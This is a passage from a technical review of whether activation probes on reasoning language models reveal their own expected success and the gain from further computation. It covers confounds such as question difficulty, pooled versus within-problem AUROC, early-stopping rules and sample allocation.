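where $A$ is the AUROC. If the other model's activations give an AUROC of 0.50, an improvement of 5 per cent raises it to only 0.525. In a version of the experiment that added Qwen3-32B, the largest difference averaged over layers was 0.034, for Gemma on trivia questions. The reported figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the best alternative, so neither predicted these questions well. At the best layers, the difference was as large as 0.08.

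Even this difference may overstate how much a model's own activations add. If Llama has stored a fact that Qwen hasn't, a probe that uses Llama's knowledge to predict Qwen's success will overestimate Qwen's chance of answering correctly. The difference therefore includes errors introduced by the other model's activations as well as information found only in the target model's. It is still evidence that the activations hold something specific to each model, because if probes detected only shared difficulty, we would not expect those trained on the target model's own activations to do better every time.

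On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations over other models' was close to zero in early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. This pattern fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts. Whether a model knows someone's birth year depends partly on its training data, which another model's activations can't reveal. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem's structure. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the other models' activations were often better, although each comparison used only 142 to 216 problems.

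Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a linear probe on input embeddings did as well as the model on the tasks tested. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers.

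### Pooled scores and single problems

Comparing attempts at the same problem rules out the question as an explanation, but most studies calculate a pooled AUROC from attempts at many problems. It compares pairs of a success and a failure, with ties counting as half. Some of these pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share that comes from the same problem, the pooled score is a weighted average:

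$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score. Every pair of attempts at the same problem is therefore tied, and the predictor's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it predicts difficulty.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one, across both questions, gives 100 pairs.

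| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | First question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Second question | Second question | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| First question | Second question | 81 | 81 |
| Second question | First question | 1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. $\lambda$ is 0.18, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988. The predictor is no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question, despite its high pooled score.

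With more problems, the within-problem part almost disappears. With 100 problems, half of each kind, only 0.36 per cent of the pairs would come from the same problem. Improving the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would then add less than 0.002 to the pooled score through that part of the formula. With one attempt per problem, which is a common design, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled score alone can't show whether a probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. The best available check in that case is to compare the probe with a strong question-only baseline.

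### High scores from difficulty alone

Bulut measured how high a pooled AUROC could be without any information about the attempt itself. For 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems, Bulut predicted whether each attempt would succeed from the results of the other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the reasoning trace or the text of the question. The same method gave 0.917 for Llama-3.3-70B on graduate-level science questions. Bulut reports that published probes on internal states score between 0.79 and 0.95.

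This means that a pooled AUROC of 0.87 is not, on its own, evidence that a probe has detected how an attempt is going. Those probes may still detect more than difficulty. A reader might also not do as well from the question alone, because the results of other attempts reveal how hard a problem is for this particular model.

Bulut then reconstructed an experiment in which Joey David had reported an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The reconstruction used the same Qwen reasoning model and 128 MATH problems as Bulut's analysis of how much luck affects success. The table shows the probe's pooled AUROC and its average within-problem AUROC on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

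| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled | Within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe distinguished well between problems but did no better than chance on attempts at the same problem. The 95 per cent interval for the within-problem score runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The pooled score also fell quickly. Bulut's explanation is that the first few activations still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

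A probe trained on many problems might miss a weak signal about the attempt, because differences between problems are much easier to use. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activation and retrained the probe. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, then stayed below 0.54. When each of the 22 problems had its own probe, three problems showed a strong signal from the start. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped most of the reasoning. Some traces therefore contain early information about the attempt, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures.

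Bulut's pre-registered test is much weaker evidence. It checked, in two other small models, whether measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as the model's uncertainty about each token, improved on a question-only baseline. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from −0.054 to +0.167. With only 33 attempts in the test, a large benefit is still possible.

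In a separate experiment, Bulut compared continuing a partial trace with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exactly matched comparisons. But only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a partial trace whose value a fresh start could not match, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens.

### Task format

Probes can also detect the format of a task instead of the property that researchers want to study. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to identify which of three types of reasoning a question required. The best probe was 100 per cent accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after they removed the linear effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

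They conclude that the probe detected only format. However, each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removed the label that the probe had to predict, which guaranteed the fall to chance. This design can't separate format from reasoning, and the model may still represent both.

Studies of success that mix easy and hard contests have a milder version of this problem. Each contest usually includes both successes and failures, so researchers can test the probe on one contest at a time.

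In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts from probes that judge finished answers. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict this from the answer or the added word alone. For three models with about two or three billion parameters, non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on trivia and 0.57 to 0.74 on two sets of questions not used in training.

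These results are promising, but the method doesn't fully rule out that the probes rely on question difficulty. A probe could predict that "True" is right after an easy question and that "False" is right after a hard one. The researchers acknowledge that their non-linear probes may combine difficulty and the answer in a similar way.

### The model's opinion of its answer

Even a probe that distinguishes between attempts may detect whether the model believes its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. Because the two usually agree, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied cases where they conflict. Lu sampled eight answers per question from each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each, asked the model whether it believed them, and kept the pair if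 the model was confident about both.

Lu then computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, using activations from before the model judged the answer. Lu computed it on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, or the reverse. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that the model rejected (AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87), whereas a direction that tracked correctness would have ranked the right answers higher.

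These conflicts are not typical answers, and any signal related to the model's opinion will fail when that opinion is mistaken. But a signal about correctness alone should not fail in this way, so the direction clearly reflects the model's opinion to some extent. Question difficulty can't explain the failures, because each question contributed one right answer and one wrong one. Lu's result is therefore evidence that some probes read the model, though they don't read correctness alone. A system that used such a probe to decide when to stop reasoning could stop at a confident mistake that more reasoning would have corrected.

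### Later tokens and larger models

Bulut's negative results come from models with at most about eight billion parameters, run at reduced precision on mathematics problems, and mostly concern the first few hundred tokens. Signals about an attempt may appear later. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* measured how certain five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters were about each token they wrote. Certainty averaged over a whole response was better at identifying questions that a model usually answered correctly than at picking out the correct responses to a single question. Information about difficulty appeared early, while the weaker information about whether a response was correct appeared mainly near the end.

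These measurements use the model's output probabilities, so its activations could contain more information. Still, the pattern suggests that probes at intermediate answers are more likely to detect something about the attempt than probes on the first few tokens. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and within-problem tests would substantially shrink the published results for intermediate-answer probes too. This is easy to test because the traces used for those results already contain several answers to the same problem.

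Early tokens also provide some evidence that probes read the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times. The probe used the first 48 tokens of attempts at logic puzzles, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. It scored the right attempt higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, each containing one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle.

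That is well above chance, but the test was small, and the results for GSM8K and another version of the model were inconclusive. The signal was strongest where the wrong attempt would commit to an answer earlier than the right attempt, so the probe may partly detect haste, as in two of Bulut's problems. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the information was visible in the text.

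Models' stated confidence may also reflect more than how hard a question is for models in general. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared attempts at questions that the same number of other models, out of three, had solved. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. However, questions that are equally hard for the other models may not be equally hard for the tested model, so some of this signal could still be information about the question.

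The comparisons between models are less limited by size, since Xiao and colleagues compared models with up to 72 billion parameters. These models are still much weaker than the strongest current ones, which may have learned more about their own abilities.

### Using information that others share

A model can use an estimate of its own success even if another model could make the same estimate. For example, it could judge difficulty from the question and use that judgement to decide how long to reason. A probe on another model might then predict the first model's success as well as a probe on the first model would. Comparisons between models test whether the information is available only from the model itself, but finding out whether the model uses it requires interventions such as steering and ablation.

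Shared information can also help a system allocate computation by showing which problems need more attempts, but it cannot show which of two attempts at the same problem to abandon. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* proposes a method that uses certainty early in the responses to determine how many to generate for a question, and certainty near the end to determine how much each response counts in the final vote. The method was 79.5 per cent accurate, compared with 78.7 per cent for a simple majority vote over 256 responses to every question, and it used 82 per cent fewer tokens. Much of this reduction may simply reflect how wasteful it is to generate 256 responses to an easy question, and the benefit of weighting the votes depended on the model.

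## Whether any signal predicts the gain from more computation

A prediction of where more computation will help can guide its use, even if any good reader of the question could make the same prediction. Results are most favourable for deciding how many answers to sample for each question. It is harder to predict whether a model should start reasoning at all, or keep going once it has an answer, and there is much less evidence that activations help with either prediction.

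### How many answers to sample

Damani and colleagues trained predictors to divide a fixed number of samples among many questions. For programming problems, a two-layer network predicted a 15-billion-parameter model's success rate on each question from the model's last activation for that question. An allocator then assigned samples one at a time, each to the question where it would most increase the expected number of solved problems.

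Suppose there are six samples to divide among three problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The allocator gives them one, two and three samples, and the model solves 2.14 problems on average, compared with 2.10 if each problem gets two. The last sample allocated adds 0.128 to the expected number of problems solved, and the best one left out would have added 0.125. A fixed budget therefore has the same effect as a threshold on the expected gain from each sample, here between 0.125 and 0.128.

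On mathematics problems, once the budget averaged at least eight samples per question, this method matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 25 to 50 per cent fewer samples. On programming problems, it helped most at smaller budgets, because at larger ones it wastes many samples if it estimates a success rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is zero.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 50 per cent figure. For the mathematics result, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the language model itself to make the predictions, which changes its activations, instead of training a probe. They also compared their method with one that generates the same number of samples for every question, even after a sample has succeeded. They assume a checker that recognises correct answers, and with such a checker one could stop at the first success. At a success rate of 0.5 and a limit of eight samples,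 that takes about two samples on average and solves the problem as often as generating all eight. Predictions are more useful when the samples have to run at the same time.

For right-or-wrong tasks, the network predicts only the success rate. The researchers then calculate the gain from this rate with the formula for repeated attempts. These results show that a prediction from activations can be good enough to calculate a gain, but they don't show that the activations encode the gain.

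The chat experiment comes closer to that. A reward model scored each response, the user got the best one, and the network directly predicted the improvement from each extra sample. This improvement depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the better of two responses scores $s/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56s$ higher on average than a single response, whether the responses are generally good or bad. Predicting average quality would therefore not help, so the network had to learn something about the gain itself.

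The saving on the full test set was only 0 to 10 per cent of samples, while perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved 15 to 25 per cent. The saving was larger, at 25 to 40 per cent, on a test set with only the tenth of questions whose scores varied least and the tenth whose scores varied most, which are the easiest to tell apart.

Damani and colleagues also predicted when a stronger method that uses more computation would give a better response than one that uses less. The next table compares the average error (cross-entropy loss) of their predictors with those of a constant prediction and a perfect one. The last column shows each predictor's improvement over the constant prediction as a share of the improvement a perfect prediction would achieve.

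| Target | Constant | Trained predictor | Perfect | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, programming | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Success rate, mathematics | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 60% |
| Larger model does better, chat | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Guided search does better, chat | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 33% |

The last two shares are very rough, because the differences are tiny and the paper rounds the losses to two decimals. Still, predicting which of two methods will do better on a question seems harder than predicting whether one method will succeed. The tasks also differ, so part of the extra difficulty may come from chat responses being harder to judge.

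Even a perfect prediction of which method does better wouldn't give the size of the gain. Suppose that on one question the strong method scores 4 points higher half the time and 1 point lower the other half, and that on another it always scores 1 point higher. The average gains are 1.5 and 1. But the target that Damani and colleagues used, which squashes each difference in score into a probability, is 0.63 for the first question and 0.73 for the second. A router that used this target and could send only one question to the strong method would choose the second, even though the first has the larger average gain.

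### Whether to think at all

Most later systems for allocating computation have relied on what the model writes or on its output probabilities. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong et al., 2026) compares eight of them. One draws more samples for questions on which the first few answers disagree, and another starts new branches where the model is unsure of its next token. According to the paper, six of the systems don't compare answering now with continuing from the same point, and the other two do so only partly or only in some configurations.

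One of the simplest choices is between reasoning and answering directly. A reasoning model can often skip its reasoning trace if the prompt already contains a fake one, such as a sentence saying that it has finished thinking. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods for stopping a trace early could also make this choice before reasoning starts. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, thinking raised accuracy on MATH problems from 78.0 to 93.0 per cent and used about 3,300 more tokens. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, those tokens have to add at least 3.3 points to be worth using, so thinking was worthwhile on average. A signal is therefore useful only if it finds the questions where thinking adds very little.

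Tan and colleagues conclude that methods based on the model's internal information mostly do better than asking the model, but that they are unstable. A useful comparison, which needs only their published averages, is with tossing a coin. If thinking scores $A_1$ with $T_1$ tokens and answering directly scores $A_0$ with $T_0$, choosing at random so as to use $T$ tokens scores

$$A_1 - \frac{T_1 - T}{T_1 - T_0}\,(A_1 - A_0).$$

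The table shows how many percentage points each method scored above or below this for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| How the method chooses | GSM8K | MATH | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Probability of a trial answer | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | +0.5 | +0.1 | −2.3 |

The activation probe was barely better than choosing at random. It scored higher on AIME problems than thinking every time (46.7 per cent against 40.0), but all the AIME percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so the difference is probably a single problem.

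This is weak evidence against activations as a predictor of the gain from thinking, because the probe predicts whether an answer is correct rather than how much thinking would help. If the model fails on a question with or without thinking, a probe that correctly predicts failure will still trigger thinking and waste tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model also had no gain to predict on MATH problems, because its "direct" answers were about as accurate as its answers with thinking and slightly longer (3,550 tokens compared with 3,462).

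The type of question might also predict the gain from more computation. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that longer reasoning would help more on probability questions where the evidence is uninformative about the outcome, but found no reliable sign of this in 15 comparisons. In one comparison, raising the reasoning limit from 24 to 160 tokens added 9.4 points on questions with uninformative evidence and 30.2 on the others, the opposite of the prediction. But the interval for that difference runs from −49.5 to +8.2 points, so these results can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

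In other experiments, Du and colleagues showed how much the gain depends on the kind of computation. They gave Qwen3-14B drafts containing 63 correct answers, for questions that it could solve from scratch. When the model had to check the draft's numbers against the question, it lost 61 of the correct answers. When it did a general review with a limit of 1,024 tokens, it lost seven, so any single estimate of the gain from "more thinking" would have been wrong for at least one of the two kinds of review.

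### Why a perfect forecast has no drift

Once a model has started reasoning, a natural idea is to watch a forecast of its final correctness and stop the model if the forecast begins to fall. Zhou and colleagues show why this doesn't work, even with a perfect forecast. If $\Phi_t$ is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given everything the model has written up to step $t$, then

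$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{trace up to } t] = \Phi_t.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the property is why the temporal-difference errors of a perfect forecast average zero. For example, if the next step has a 0.75 chance of revealing an approach that raises the forecast to 0.9 and a 0.25 chance of revealing a dead end that lowers it to 0.1, the forecast should already be 0.7. The errors average zero whether further reasoning improves or worsens the answer, because the forecast already accounts for that effect.

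Current correctness, $\pi_t$, has no such restriction. Zhou and colleagues call its expected change over the next step the drift, $b_t$. Since current and final correctness are the same at the end of a trace, all the drift still to come must add up to the difference between them now:

$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\Big|\, \text{trace up to } t\Big].$$

The left side is the gain from finishing the trace. The table shows invented averages for two kinds of trace.

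| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current correctness, eroding traces | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Current correctness, improving traces | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Forecast of final correctness, both kinds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Stopping at the start gains 0.30 on the eroding traces and loses 0.30 on the improving ones, but the average forecast is flat for both. Estimating the gain from more computation therefore also requires knowing current correctness.

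The argument applies only to forecasts that keep all the relevant information. A probe reads one activation at a time, so its forecast can lose information that earlier activations contained. Suppose a clue in one activation puts the chance of success at 0.8, and the next activation lacks that clue. A probe that makes the best use of each activation would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, the estimate without the clue, although the model's chances haven't changed. Zhou and colleagues found that changes in their probe for final correctness were about as predictable as changes in their probe for current correctness, and they couldn't tell whether lost information or poor training was responsible. So a falling probe score isn't good evidence of harm either.

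In principle, subtracting one probe's output from the other's would estimate the gain, but the probes would need to be very accurate. For the smaller of the two main models (1.5 billion parameters), the calibration error was 0.074 for current correctness and 0.138 for final correctness. Both errors are larger than the average loss of 0.036 that Zhou and colleagues measured when the model continued from a correct answer.

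### What perfect stopping would gain

That loss, the average over 379 points, matters because a stopping rule can raise accuracy only by stopping where finishing would do more harm than good. Such points are concentrated in particular problems. Zhou and colleagues generated eight traces for each of 367 problems, and 100 of the 2,936 traces had a correct answer early on and a wrong one at the end. Ten problems produced 40 of these. A predictor that recognised such problems from the question could avoid some of the losses, but differences between problems accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

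Plots of accuracy against reasoning length often make overthinking look much more common than it is. They usually show accuracy only among the traces still running at each length, and traces on easy problems finish first. Suppose three of four traces have a correct answer, and then two of the correct ones finish. Accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75 to 50 per cent, although no answer has changed.

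Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the answers, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the plotted accuracy | From answers changing | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | −4.4 points | +20.0 | −24.4 |

Among unfinished traces, more reasoning helped on balance. The gain was far larger than the two points that 2,048 tokens must add to be worth using at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. The same was true of every other model and setting tested up to 4,096 tokens. From 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain for the smaller model was still positive, but too uncertain to rule out harm.

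Using the correct answers to stop each trace at the first checkpoint where the model was right shows the most that early stopping could achieve. This raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 per cent for the smaller model and from 77.5 to 80.0 per cent for the larger. These gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points come from only two traces out of 110 and two out of 80, so the true ceiling could easily be twice as high or close to zero. The result also covers only one setting, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a checkpoint every 512.

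Perfect stopping also used 39 per cent fewer tokens, but a perfect estimate of the value of computation could save more. The procedure let a trace run to the end if it never had a correct answer at any checkpoint, which happened in about 21 per cent of the smaller model's traces. If these traces all reached the token limit, they account for half of the tokens that the procedure still used. With a perfect estimate, the procedure would have stopped them at once.

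Practical rules did much worse. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of published and new stopping rules on the smaller model's traces, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two answers in a row agreed used about 1,200 fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. The checkpoints were too far apart to test some methods fairly, and the replays left out rules that depend on the probability of the answer. The results are consistent with *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, where a probe reduced token use by 19 per cent without lowering accuracy, because that probe didn't improve accuracy either.

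One of the new rules used activations to predict drift. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict how the output of their current-correctness probe would change by the next paragraph, and stopped a trace once the predicted losses added up to a threshold. On the smaller model, this saved 184 tokens per problem and lost 2.8 points. The rule stopped 13 per cent of the traces that would have kept a correct answer, but it did not stop either of the two that went on to lose one.

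Two traces are far too few to show that such a network can't work. The network also learned from changes in another probe's output rather than in graded answers, so it may have learned to predict that probe's mistakes. The rule added up past losses, but the decision to stop depends on future losses.

### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model's answer often stops changing well before its reasoning ends, but stopping the reasoning at that point can lower accuracy. In the *VERS* experiment, the researcher asked Qwen3-1.7B for an answer after every paragraph and counted the answer as settled only once four in a row agreed. Stopping then lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

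This may seem to conflict with the 3.6 points that Zhou and colleagues' model lost by continuing, but they looked only at correct answers, and the settled answers included wrong ones. If a share $c$ of answers is correct, continuing repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones and damages a share $d$ of the correct ones, the average gain is

$$(1-c)\,r - c\,d.$$

With $d = 0.036$ and 80 per cent of answers correct, continuing improves accuracy if it repairs more than 14 per cent of the wrong answers. With 95 per cent correct, the threshold rises to 68 per cent. The same amount of further reasoning can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones, even if the model repairs the same share of its mistakes on both.

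The researcher also tested a third option, continuing the traces while steering the model along a direction that discourages it from checking its work. This cut the later thinking by 75 per cent and changed accuracy by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +2.7. Continuing without steering takes about 2,400 more tokens than stopping, so steering probably saves around 1,800 tokens, worth 1.8 points at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. On these estimates, steering is 1.5 points better than continuing without it and 3 points better than stopping, but the interval is too wide to be confident of either.

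The direction is the same for every question, so it removes useful checks along with useless ones. When the researcher applied it throughout the reasoning on MATH problems, accuracy didn't change at the easiest of the five levels but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. A signal that separated useful checks from useless ones would be very valuable. In a sample of 1,000 traces, the model's answer was already right before 43 per cent of the paragraphs in which it expressed doubt, and 97 per cent of those checks left the answer unchanged.

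*VERS* reports one of the closest things to a probe for the gain from further reasoning. At the end of each paragraph, the probe predicts whether the model is about to start a check that will turn a wrong answer into a right one, with an AUROC of 0.84. But a probe could score well on this task by detecting that the answer is wrong and that the model is about to check it, without predicting whether the check will work.

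Suppose that 20 of 100 paragraphs come just before a check of a wrong answer, and that five of those checks work. A probe that recognises the 20 perfectly, but has no idea which checks will work, gives them all the same high score. Of the 95 other paragraphs, it ranks 80 below the five useful ones and ties with 15, so its AUROC is

$$\frac{80 + 0.5 \times 15}{95} \approx 0.92.$$

A probe could therefore score 0.84 without predicting at all whether a check will succeed. To predict that, it would have to separate successful from unsuccessful checks of wrong answers. The two attempts in *VERS* to make steering selective didn't improve the balance between accuracy and length. We would expect this if the probe can't separate those checks, but steering could also have failed for other reasons.

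### Answering now or continuing from the same point

Chu and colleagues measured the gain most directly. They generated four traces for each of 1,819 problems from GSM8K and MATH, using Qwen3-8B and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Every 256 tokens, they made the model answer immediately and compared that answer with the answers it gave after four separate continuations of 256 tokens. This gave them 218,280 comparisons. They fitted their predictors on 80 per cent of the problems and tested them on the rest.

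| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that one continuation repaired | 26.6% | 18.9% |
| Wrong answers that at least one of four repaired | 35.7% | 26.0% |
| Right answers that one continuation damaged | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Right answers that at least one of four damaged | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Some of this "repair" may just be the model finishing its first attempt. An answer forced after 256 tokens may be wrong only because the model was cut off before the end of that attempt.

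Repairs are at least ten times as common as damage, so knowing whether the answer is wrong is most of what a controller needs. Ignoring later steps, continuing is worthwhile when the probability that the answer is wrong exceeds

$$\frac{d + \lambda L}{r + d},$$

where $L$ is the 256 tokens of the continuation. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ this is 0.06 for Qwen3-8B and 0.10 for the DeepSeek model. A controller that assumed average rates of repair and damage everywhere would therefore stop once current correctness reached 0.94 or 0.90. This may be why thresholds of around 0.9 on a correctness probe work quite well, even though the probe doesn't predict the gain.

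Wrong answers differ widely in their chance of repair, however. If every wrong answer from Qwen3-8B had the same 26.6 per cent chance, at least one of four continuations would succeed 71 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 35.7 per cent. Where any continuation worked, about three quarters of them did, and repair was probably very unlikely at most of the other points. The results of three continuations also predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94 for both models, whether the fourth would repair a wrong answer. These differences give a signal something substantial to predict beyond whether the answer is wrong.

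The signals that Chu and colleagues tested only weakly predicted the gain from more computation. The best was answer stability, the share of up to four recent answers that matched the current one. Its AUROC for predicting which wrong answers at least one continuation would correct was 0.66 for Qwen3-8B and 0.67 for the DeepSeek model, and it remained somewhat predictive after they controlled for the dataset, the difficulty of the problem and the position in the trace. Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answer predicted these corrections no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, though low confidence may still show that an answer is wrong.

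They then used the signals to divide a budget among 372 problems, one 256-token step at a time, and measured average accuracy across the range of budgets. The table shows the relative improvement over giving every problem a step in turn.

| What the controller uses to choose the next step | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability that the answer is wrong | +1.78% | +1.55% |
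| Separate predictions of repair and damage | +1.08% | +1.60% |
| Direct prediction of the gain per token | +1.57% | +2.26% |
| Actual results of three other continuations | +1.44% | +5.41% |

The controller that predicted the gain directly scored 0.21 per cent lower than the one that only detected wrong answers for Qwen3-8B, and 0.70 per cent higher for the DeepSeek model. Only the second difference is statistically significant, and it corresponds to about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. When Chu and colleagues applied the same controllers to a Llama model without refitting them, the one that predicted the gain scored 0.61 per cent lower than the one that detected wrong answers.

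The last row helps to explain why. For the DeepSeek model, better knowledge of the gain would have helped a lot, so the weak signals were a limitation. For Qwen3-8B, even the results of other continuations from the same point were no more useful than detecting wrong answers. This seems to be because the controllers looked only one step ahead, and a step that sets up a later repair shows no immediate gain.

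In a further experiment, on groups of four problems, Chu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing steps with full knowledge of the results. For Qwen3-8B, always taking the step with the best immediate result was 2.7 per cent worse than taking turns among the problems, while planning the whole sequence was 7.1 per cent better. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 3.3 and 11.6 per cent, both better. Even a perfect probe for the gain from the next 256 tokens could therefore be a poor guide to allocating computation.

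The gain also depends on the length of the continuation. On a subset of 200 problems, continuations of 128, 256 and 512 tokens repaired 19.0, 26.6 and 36.0 per cent of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers. The average gain per 1,000 tokens fell from 0.137 at 128 tokens to 0.090 at 512, but at all three lengths it was far above the 0.01 needed to justify 1,000 tokens at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

Some signals also used more computation than they saved. Agreement between four parallel traces slightly improved the DeepSeek model's score when Chu and colleagues ignored the extra traces' tokens, but made it 17 per cent worse than taking turns when they counted those tokens. A second model that graded each reasoning step did even worse. A probe on activations would have a clear advantage, because the model computes its activations anyway.

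This study tested confidence, answer stability, agreement between traces, uncertainty about the answer's tokens and the second model's grades as signals, but it did not test activation probes. The small improvements therefore show the limits of those signals and of simple one-step controllers. Activations may still contain better information about the gain.

Two reasoning probes come closest to answering this. The network trained by Zhou and colleagues predicted changes in another probe's output, and the *VERS* probe predicted when a successful check would start. Neither was trained on the measured difference between stopping and continuing. The obvious next experiment is to record activations at the points where Chu and colleagues graded both options, and train a linear probe to predict the difference. Among wrong answers, answer stability predicts repairs with an AUROC of about 0.66, and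 the new probe would need to do clearly better. Predicting repairs from other continuations gives 0.94, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement.

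## When a signal counts as an estimate of the value of computation

A probe that accurately predicted the gain from further reasoning would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model itself estimates that gain. The probe might combine pieces of information that the model never puts together. The best argument that models do contain such estimates has four steps:

1. A model's activations carry information about its expected success.
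2. This information affects how long the model reasons.
3. Training rewarded the model for using computation where it was worthwhile.
4. So the function of this information is to estimate the value of computation.

The last step relies on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation from the philosophy of cognitive science, which Harding (2023) outlines in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. On this theory, part of a system represents something if it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a task, and if selection or learning made that performance reliable. If learning shaped a model to reason for the right length, the internal state that helps it do so would represent how much reasoning is worthwhile.

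### Information, use and error

Harding proposes three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. We might explain this mistake by saying that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if activations can misrepresent a word.

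Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can encode information incidentally, even when it is only random noise. To test whether a model uses the information, Harding suggests ablating it while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This is hard because one activation can carry information about many properties. Difficulty, expected success and expected length are correlated, so an intervention on one would probably affect the others. If the model then stopped at worse times, we wouldn't know which of the three it had been using.

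*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. An internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because that information plays no part in how anyone finds their way. For the value of computation, the relevant behaviour would be continuing when more reasoning is worthwhile and stopping when it isn't, across many kinds of problem.

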